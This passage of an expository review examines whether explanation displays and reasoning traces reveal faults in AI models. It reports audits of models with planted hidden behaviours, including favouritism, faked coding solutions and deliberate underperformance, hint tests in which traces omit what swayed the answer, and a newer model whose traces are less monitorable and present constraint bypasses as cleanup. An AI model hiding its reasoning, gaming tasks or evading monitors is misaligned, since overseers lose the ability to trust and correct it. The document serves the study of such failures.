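The paper concludes that only concept scores led people to reject the faulty model conclusively, and only when those people knew about the cues. No display was effective for people who had not been told about them. Still, heat maps and concept scores seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty model even among these people. In the paper's table, their median rating for it was a point lower than for the sound model, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The influential training pictures lowered the rating of the sound model too, which looks more like general suspicion. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, and a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from selling the model.

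The concept scores cover only the concepts that the user thinks to test, so a hospital tag on an X-ray will show up only if someone already suspects it. The heat maps often marked the tag even for models that ignored it, so they did not faithfully show what those models used.

Other results from the same year were more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown spurious cues. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), online workers looked for a planted fault in how a model dealt with missing values. Workers consistently did better than those who saw predictions alone if they used SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution to a prediction, or a GAM, a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each input. Those who used LIME did not share this advantage. A display's usefulness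 can evidently depend on the kind of fault.

All these displays explain the model's behaviour only on inputs the user already has. To see how much this matters, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a smiley patch on any picture made the model answer "bullfrog", and a fork in the scene sometimes made it answer "cicada". Users who have no picture with a fork in it won't discover the fork trigger, however good their heat maps are.

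The heat maps did poorly even when the trigger was in the picture. Casper and colleagues measured how well 16 such methods picked out the planted patch, and most struggled to beat a program that only marks the edges in an image. They then tried seven methods that search for failures by constructing new images to provoke a given answer, so each image is itself a candidate for the trigger. These methods were better at finding triggers, even though they had no examples to work from, but they still left much room for improvement.

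### Auditing language models with a known secret

The equivalent test for language models is an auditing exercise, in which investigators try to identify a behaviour planted in a model. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with the reward-pleasing model from the soup example. Four teams with differing access to the model looked for its hidden objective, and three found it. Four teams are too few to compare displays, and the exercise can't be rerun with people who know the answer.

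Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, solved that problem by replacing the people. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another fakes solutions to programming problems it can't solve. None readily admits to its behaviour when asked.

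The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent that chose its own next steps. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. It ended each attempt by giving ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 set-ups, so every percentage below is based on 896 attempts.

| What the investigator could use | Behaviour identified |
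|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat with a second reply, steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another has it write the user's next message, and the third supplies the first words of its reply. For each tool, a second model writes up to a hundred varied inputs and runs them all at once. When the investigator had to think of its own inputs instead, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

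Among the tools that examine a model's internals, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe internal activity, did better and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Together, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on those that most strongly resisted disclosing their behaviour.

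In a few cases an autoencoder made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone raised a specific law. On one version of this model, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about policy until the bias appeared, as an internals display is supposed to do. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool, and on the same model activation oracles succeeded 14 times and two of the automated prompting tools 15 times each. With the model that favours people from Anthropic, no internal tool helped. Automated user messages succeeded 15 and 14 times out of 16 on two versions of that model, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, which exposed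 the favouritism.

Questioning a model in many different ways therefore seems a better first step than looking inside it, at least for planted behaviours like these. The design may have made the autoencoder look worse than it is. The tool always returned features from the same 50 general prompts, so the investigator couldn't choose the text to analyse, and a behaviour that depends on the situation may barely show up in those prompts. The autoencoder also came from the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for what the altered models had learned. AuditBench did not include attribution graphs, which might have done better or worse.

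The planted behaviours also differ from the failures that developers worry about most. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant them may leave clearer marks inside a model than a fault that emerges on its own, in which case internal tools would do even worse in practice. But they also cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

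### Evidence that the investigator did not use

AuditBench also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, separately from whether the investigator succeeded with the tool. Often the evidence was there and the investigator still failed. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap. It resembles the dog classifier case, where people saw that the heat map was odd but did not reject the model.

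Some failures occurred because the investigator misinterpreted the evidence. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the autoencoder produced the feature about competitive programming mentioned above, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for faked solutions. For a model that becomes increasingly excitable during a conversation, the investigator read summaries that described the growing enthusiasm but attributed it to flattery. As the researchers note, checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy, but someone first has to think of the right one.

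The tools could also distract the investigator. When steered towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. When the investigator had summaries of standard test conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of the attempts that used the summaries, it tested ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which hardly ever came up otherwise. A wrong or irrelevant display therefore hinders even a careful investigator, because it takes the place of questions that would have worked.

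A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might narrow this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest. Nobody has repeated their comparison with human experts, who might benefit from a list of features either more or less than Haiku did.

### A map of many traces

Researchers can also look for failure modes by plotting many attempts in one picture. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that tested interactive formats) does this for multiple-choice questions. It analyzes reasoning traces, not internal activity. For each intermediate point in a trace, the tool calculates how close the reasoning so far is to each answer option. It then draws all the points on a flat map using t-SNE, a method that places items with similar numbers near one another.

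Suppose the warehouse question offered 2,527 and 3,527 among its options, and the model attempted it and similar subtractions hundreds of times. Each trace would become a path across the map. If the failed paths stayed with the successful ones until the last column and only then turned towards the wrong option, a researcher would have good reason to suspect that the error arose at the leading digit. The map needs careful reading, though, because t-SNE preserves which points are close together much better than how far apart separate groups are.

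With real models, the maps distinguished strong models from weak ones and right answers from wrong ones. They also revealed undesirable patterns in the reasoning, such as low consistency and high uncertainty. These patterns are more general than a diagnosis such as "it drops the borrow." A developer can use them to choose which traces to examine, but still has to read those traces to find the cause.

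### Does anyone need the picture?

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also show that their tool can be useful without its map. Users can turn the numbers behind the map into a verifier, a program that predicts a property such as whether a trace will end in the right answer, and this verifier improved the accuracy of the model's answers. A person may still need the map to notice which property is worth predicting.

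In the case of the false citation, the strongest evidence was also a measurement, which showed that turning down the "known" features made the model decline. The graph helped by suggesting which of 30 million features to change. Lindsey and colleagues say that the raw graph data was "not particularly useful on its own" and that an interactive interface was essential. Their claim is credible given the tens of thousands of arrows, but they built the interface and did not compare it with an alternative such as a ranked table of the same features.

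Automated investigators already work from text instead of pictures. In AuditBench, the investigator received the autoencoder's output as a list of text labels. The raw lists were too long and noisy to use, so another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed features that concerned only grammar or formatting, and positions in the text where the active features had no common theme. Activation oracles go further and describe the internal activity in sentences. A language model therefore selects the evidence, interprets it and judges the result, and a person sees only the conclusion.

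This makes it possible to audit far more models than human teams could. But an activation oracle's sentences, like ReasonDiag's red marks, are one model's interpretation of another. People who rely on them have less chance to notice a mistake than people who can open a feature and read the passages its label is based on.

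## Does a display show what the model actually did?

A display can mislead even a careful reader if it does not match the computation behind the answer. For example, the column-by-column trace for the warehouse problem would be misleading if the model had found its digits some other way. Readers couldn't tell from the trace, because the text would be the same in either case. Researchers therefore change something the model depends on, such as the question, the trace or the model's weights, and check whether the display changes as it should.

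### The hint test

The most common check on a reasoning trace is to ask the model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. Suppose a model answers 2,527 to the warehouse question, but 3,527 when told that a colleague got 3,527. If the new trace works through the columns without mentioning the colleague, it omits one of the causes of the answer, because the hint changed it.

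Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using models that wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. In one hint, reproduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), the user thinks the answer is a certain option but is "curious to hear what you think". Another hint was a pattern: the right option always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the hints, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, according to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In their traces, the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

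In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on models trained to reason. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training rewarded using hints, the models used them more, but fewer than 2% of the traces mentioned this.

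### Twelve models and two judges

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. All six hints pointed to the same wrong option, picked at random for each question. A case counted only if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the trace and judged whether it showed that the answer depended on the hint. As a second method, Young searched the traces for telltale phrases and gave the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

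The table covers the five hints that added text to the question. Each hint had 5,976 chances to change an answer.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
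| A tag beside the question contains the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of all cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a very poor predictor of its rate.

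Young concludes that traces are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, meaning the professor's opinion or the supposed earlier answer. For the professor's opinion, this depends entirely on the method used to judge the traces, as the hint has the second-lowest acknowledgment rate with one method and the highest with the other. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 checked for signs that the answer depended on him. A trace that notes the professor's view, works through the question and happens to agree with him passes the first check but may fail the second. Young reports that agreement between classifiers on this hint was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance. The ranking of models also changes with the method. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh with one and first with the other, and there are no human labels to show which method is more accurate.

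The rate for the earlier conversation may also be low because models sometimes change their answer to a hard question for no particular reason. When that happens, there is no influence from the hint to acknowledge in the trace. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed 186 answers, so chance probably accounts for at most about that many of the 650 changes. Excluding that many would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 50%, still the lowest in that column.

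DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Any one of these could be enough to explain it. The rate from a hint test therefore can't serve as a general score for how far to believe a model's traces, but it is more useful for comparing models tested with the same hints and judge.

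The test does suggest that the trace is a better place than the final answer to look for mentions of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that in 55.4% of cases only the trace mentioned the hint. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a brief answer that justifies one option would leave out most of the trace even without suppression. If a product hides the trace, its users will learn of the hint only if the summary includes it.

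### Leaving something out and making something up

A trace that never mentions the colleague may still report the subtraction accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, and a trace has to compress it into a single sequence of words. They applied other measures of faithfulness to traces from Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the flagged traces counted as faithful on those measures. Traces also mentioned hints much more often when the models could use more tokens.

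This is a good reason not to call every such trace a fabrication. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint word doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful. But if the colleague's remark decided the answer, a reader who never learns of it is missing the most important fact, whatever we call the omission.

Other tests change the trace instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then let Claude models finish. In the boxes example, a researcher could replace step 4 with "3 − 1 = 2". If the model still answered 3,527, the answer would not depend on that line. According to Young's summary, the main finding is that how much the answer depends on the trace varies a great deal from task to task.

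Some traces contain errors that don't carry through to the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model works out the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment. The written steps don't lead to 13, so the model must have found it in some way that the text leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a different kind of mismatch. Researchers read a model's internal activity and found that it had settled on an answer early but kept producing text that looked like deliberation.

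Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its steps are also sound. This confuses whether the reasoning is correct with whether the trace shows what the model computed. The line "4 − 1 = 3" is a mistake in the warehouse problem, but it may accurately report what the model computed, and a developer looking for the fault would want to see it.

### Shorter traces from a newer model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company says the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Monitorability is how well a reader, usually a second model, can work out what the model did and why from its trace. OpenAI adds that Astra is better at controlling what its trace contains and less likely to include incriminating information. The company based its warnings about evasion largely on tests in which it told Astra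 to avoid detection, but it also found a decline in monitorability under ordinary conditions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these ordinary tests, some of which work like the hint test. The researchers change something in the task, Astra responds, and GPT-5.6 Sol reads the trace and judges whether the change influenced the answer. The score depends on both detecting real influences and not reporting absent ones. Astra scored lower than its predecessor for most trace lengths.

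Most of the decline came from traces that were shorter, and sometimes empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. An empty trace doesn't misstate the model's reasoning, but it leaves a display with nothing to show. In two tests the gap remained even with long traces, and one of these is more troubling. In a set of health questions, the change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the trace looked independent of the change. Oddly, Astra's final answers in the same test mentioned the change more often than its predecessor's did.

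A low score can also result from the reader misjudging the trace. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra scored lower when its traces were short, which OpenAI attributes mostly to the monitoring model's threshold for treating a trace as suspicious. Wording also contributed, since Astra's traces tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were more explicit that it bypassed the constraint. The same wording might also mislead a person.

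Traces may well become even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times before producing a token, so more of the work can happen without words. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies taking the technique further. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists training pressures that could also make traces less informative. Developers may train a model against a monitor that reads its trace, or accidentally let the trace affect how answers are graded. Even without such a leak, the same model writes both the trace and the answer, so training that improves how answers look can change the trace as well. The paper adds another pressure, which is rewards that fail to match what the developers wanted.

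### When the picture comes from inside the model

Internals displays are computed from the model's own numbers, but they can still fail to reflect what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heat maps for image classifiers by replacing a trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. A map that explains what the model learned should change greatly when the learning is gone. Some methods passed this test, but others, including the popular Guided Backpropagation, produced much the same maps as before, because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. The same check works for highlighted words. If a model with random weights produces the same highlighting, the highlighting reflects the sentence rather than the model. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the model, but not that the map is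 right.

Attention weights led to a longer dispute. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace substituted very different attention weights in text classifiers, often with almost no change in the prediction. If two very different sets of highlighted words fit the same output, it is hard to call either set the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had worked out the substitute weights separately for each input, rather than taking them from a trained model. They also pointed out that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Both papers studied an older type of network, so their results don't carry over directly to current language models. Heavy attention on a word is still a reason to remove the word and see whether the output changes.

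The labels that people give to neurons and features can also be wrong, because they depend on which texts people looked at. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a given neuron seemed to share a clear theme in one collection of texts, but a different theme in another. Someone who had seen only one collection would have thought their label was well supported. The obvious precaution is to look at several collections, and at texts that activate the neuron weakly as well as strongly.

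The gaps described earlier make a missing arrow in an attribution graph very hard to interpret. Suppose a graph for the warehouse problem has no arrow from "borrow pending" to the wrong digit. The borrow may have had no influence, or the arrow may have been pruned because it was weak. The influence may also have passed through an error node, or the model's attention may have failed to fetch the borrow, a failure the graph can't explain. An arrow that is present is easier to check because researchers can test it on the original model.

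### A second model between the trace and the reader

A diagram of a trace can also mislead if the model that labels the steps gets a label wrong. According to Felder and colleagues, ReTrace uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to label and summarize DeepSeek-R1's trace, and checks that the labels and summaries have the right format. That check can't detect a wrong label.

ReTrace's own illustration seems to contain a few labelling errors. In the problem it shows, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet. R1 calculates that she needs another $5, then redoes the sums, rereads the question and sets up an equation, getting the same result each time. ReTrace distinguishes "Correction", which fixes a mistake, from "Re-examine", which checks earlier work without progress, but Gemini labelled three passages of pure rechecking as corrections. It also put the first calculations, such as half of $100, under "Define Goal".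 A reader who trusted the labels would believe that R1 had made mistakes and fixed them, when it was right from the start.

Gemini's summary of that phase also adds its own judgement, describing R1 as having "rigorously verified" its answer. Approving words like this could partly explain why people rated the reasoning as sounder in nested boxes than in raw text, though Felder and colleagues did not test this.

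One illustration can't establish an error rate, and the list of labels comes from earlier research that validated it with human annotators. But readers attribute everything in the boxes to the model that answered the question. A false "Correction" label looks like R1's behaviour, just as a false red mark in ReasonDiag looks like an error in the trace. Readers can open the box and compare the label with the original lines, but they have little reason to unless something seems odd. It would help to have people label a sample of traces by hand and to show the disagreement rate in the tool.

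### Should anyone read a trace as thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a reasoning trace does not show what the model actually did. They hold that a trace is text that makes a right answer more likely, and that its resemblance to human scratch work does not show that it serves the same purpose. Writing "aha" only adds one word to the input for the next step of the computation, so it does not necessarily mean the model has had an insight.

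Their best evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Each training example included the steps a search program called A* took to solve the maze and the path it found. Because A* has strict rules, a program could check every line of the models' traces, which nobody can do for R1's monologues. The validity of a trace was only loosely correlated with whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with the search steps for different mazes. These models found paths about as well as before, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, and those trained on wrong intermediate steps with correct final answers did better than those trained on correct steps.

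The maze models were trained on complicated mazes but failed on open grids with no walls, and often produced extremely long traces for these trivial problems. The space that ReTrace's timeline gives to longer stretches of text is therefore not a measure of difficulty.

On the other side are more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that traces are incomplete but want developers to keep them readable, because a monitor can search them for signs of misbehaviour. They give two reasons why this might work:

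- Necessity. In a standard Transformer, the usual design for language models, information moves only upwards through the layers while the model computes a token. A result from a high layer can reach the lower layers again only as a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace.
- Propensity. On easier tasks the model could do without the trace but tends to write its reasoning down anyway. Traces have contained lines as blunt as "Let's hack".

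Necessity is the stronger reason, but it shows only that some information must pass through the tokens, not that people can read it. For readability, Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that models learn from human text and so far tend to use words in their ordinary sense. The necessity argument also doesn't cover short problems. A model can subtract 1,785 from 4,312 without writing anything, so the warehouse trace might have played no part in producing the answer. The argument is also weaker for designs like Astra's, which can do more work between one word and the next.

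The maze experiments show that a trace can help a model without making sense. They don't show that large models' traces are meaningless, because large models are first trained on vast amounts of human writing and the maze models were not. The strong version of the sceptical view is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than monitors with access only to actions and final outputs. Reading the trace would not have helped if it had no regular connection with the model's behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that any such connection may be accidental, but even an accidental connection is good enough for monitoring as long as it lasts.

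Their advice that ordinary users should base trust on verifying the solution is better supported. They cite the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues as proof that traces make people accept more wrong answers. The acceptance rates showed that the experiment doesn't prove this, but the advice doesn't depend on it. The benefit that Korbak and colleagues describe comes from lines such as "Let's hack", which are strong evidence of a problem. Korbak and colleagues warn that a clean trace is only weak evidence that there is no problem, and clean traces are mostly what a user sees when deciding whether to believe an answer.

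Kambhampati and colleagues expect that training only for right answers may make traces less readable, and so do Korbak and colleagues, but they disagree about whether to resist this change. Kambhampati's group would let developers drop readable words altogether if that improved the answers, while Korbak's group would have developers weigh the loss of monitoring before choosing such a design.

### Can a reader just check the argument?

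A simple reply to all these worries is that a reader can check the steps and ignore how the model got there, because an argument is good or bad whoever produced it. If every line of a subtraction is right, the result is right, even if the model found the digits in some other way.

Readers can usually judge an answer without knowing whether the displayed steps produced it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 by treating 4/5 and 0.8 as a reason for the result. The answer came from the hint, and the written steps had little effect on it. A reader who knows some mathematics can reject the derivation without knowing this, because the last step plainly doesn't follow.

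Such a reader needs a complete argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring traces for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, whether it contains the reasoning the answer requires). A proof can have full coverage, but a recommendation to hire one applicant over another usually can't. Every reason in it may be true, and the choice may still have depended on something it leaves out. The reply also doesn't help people who can't check the steps, like most participants in the exam experiment.

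Checking an explanation on its merits cannot show whether it describes what the model did. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The attribution graph by Lindsey and colleagues instead showed a combination of features for adding numbers of roughly that size and features for more exact calculation. The school method is correct arithmetic, so checking the explanation would not reveal this difference. A developer who believed the explanation would look for mistakes in sums with a lot of carrying, and might never test the rough estimates.

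Barez and colleagues imagine a more serious case, in which a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and its trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who rely on the trace will look for a detection failure, even though the car detected the cyclist and misclassified it.

Auditors have the hardest time detecting a hint's influence when the answer is right. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. With a helpful hint, a reader can check both the argument and the answer and find nothing wrong. The model may still have followed the hint, and it may do the same when a hint is wrong. An auditor has to ask the question again without the hint to find out whether the model relied on it.

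## What makes a display convincing when the answer is wrong?

A display can show the model's work accurately and still convince people more than it should. In the faulty subtraction, the clerk has no more reason to accept 3,527 if the model writes "clearly, 4 − 1 = 3" instead of "4 − 1 = 3", or spreads the same four steps over forty lines. Researchers have tested such features by changing one and keeping the answer the same. Most of the systems in these experiments are older than today's reasoning models, and one was only a formula for pricing flats.

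### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read 40 model answers each and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each answer came with an explanation that the model wrote after answering. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

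The researchers compared these probabilities with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants. They used two measures:

- Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and only six are right, the gap for that group of answers is 0.3.
- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

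| | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between model and people the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. The calibration gap was large for the two older models and small for GPT-4o mini, though either the newer model or the trivia questions could explain the small gap. The discrimination gap was large for all three. If the confidence ratings follow bell curves, people's discrimination scores correspond to a d' of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the models' to about 0.9 to 1.1. The models' confidence therefore contained much information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations did not convey most of it to readers.

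To test the effect of length, the researchers showed 179 participants rewritten explanations. The long versions typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The barest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident with a short explanation than with the bare statement, and most confident with a long one. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

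This is good evidence that extra text can reassure people without informing them, but weaker evidence that length itself reassures them, because a longer explanation also contains more reasons. A reader who can't check the physics might take three reasons as better support than one, which would be sensible if models could find three reasons only for right answers. Padding an explanation with repetition would test whether length matters when the number of reasons stays the same.

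The participants had little knowledge of their own to check the text against. On the exam questions, they also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Beyond some length, adding more words may also stop making an explanation more convincing. Readers of the exam answers, for example, found R1's full traces helpful less often than much shorter explanations.

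### Confident wording

The rewritten explanations also varied in how sure they sounded. Each step up, from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", raised people's confidence with all three models. The researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, as with the closing sentences in Sun's experiment.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked whether a confident tone also hides errors in the reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one item containing a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the source dataset. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted error: a missing necessary step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. They separately varied the tone by adding words such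 as "might" and "seems" or phrases such as "without doubt".

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
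| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Hedged tone | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral tone | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident tone | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

When the tone was confident, people reported fewer errors, but their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system did not rise significantly. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny. The error-reporting rates for the three tones seem to cover sound reasoning as well as faulty, because all three are lower than the rate for faulty items alone, which was about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, which would mean that people were less inclined to report errors but no worse at seeing them. Park and colleagues also report that the effect was most pronounced for missing steps, so people probably did miss some real errors.

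The lack of an effect on trust is harder to reconcile with the other experiments. Steyvers's participants read a direct statement of how sure the model was, and most could not judge the answer for themselves. In the moral cases, the confident words were spread through the reasoning, and nearly everyone has a view on whether behaviour is acceptable. Either difference might explain why tone had less influence on trust in the moral cases.

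People relied on that view when they judged the reasoning, too. The table shows how often they reported an error, depending on whether the verdict matched the dataset's label:

| | Verdict matched | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Step left out | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

It is reasonable to suspect the reasoning behind a bad conclusion, since sound reasoning should seldom lead to one. But readers with this habit leave faulty reasoning unchecked when they like its conclusion. If the clerk expects about 3,500 boxes to remain, he or she will pay less attention to "4 − 1 = 3" than if the model had answered 9,527.

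"Blind trust", Park and colleagues' term for the danger, is too strong for their data. Average trust was below the middle of the scale for every kind of reasoning, and it was much lower among people who noticed a planted error (1.99) than among those who missed one (3.12). People who missed the error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, which is unsurprising, since they had seen nothing wrong. The results for missing steps are more worrying. In 27.5% of the items with a missing step, the participant missed the error and also gave the verdict or the system a rating of at least 5, about twice the share for other errors.

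A missing step is hard to notice because there is no wrong sentence to point to, and readers may assume the model left it out because it was obvious. Participants in this experiment at least knew to look for errors, since the first question asked about them, while someone reading an answer in a chat app gets no such reminder.

Missing steps were also the most common error the researchers found in the reasoning of six current models. That estimate relies on GPT-5.2 as the judge, and models have trouble detecting omissions too. When tested, the judge caught between 31% and 90% of planted omissions, depending on its instructions, and at 90% it also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

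### Does the wording match the model's confidence?

Relying on confident wording would work well if models sounded confident mainly when they had reason to. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much this would help by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. People's discrimination rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, still better than the original 0.589. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because people who know that the model is probably wrong still don't know which other option is right.

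Reasoning models don't provide such a match by default. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared wording with internal confidence throughout the reasoning traces of seven models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways: from the model's internal activity, from its token probabilities, and by having it write the step again several times and counting how often it wrote something consistent. The match for a step is then

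match = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

so a step that sounds 0.9 decisive when the internal confidence is 0.6 scores 0.7.

How decisive the wording was gave little indication of whether the answer was right. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, correctly answered 65% of a set of multi-step reasoning questions but only 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its average decisiveness was nearly the same on both sets, at 0.54 and 0.55 respectively.

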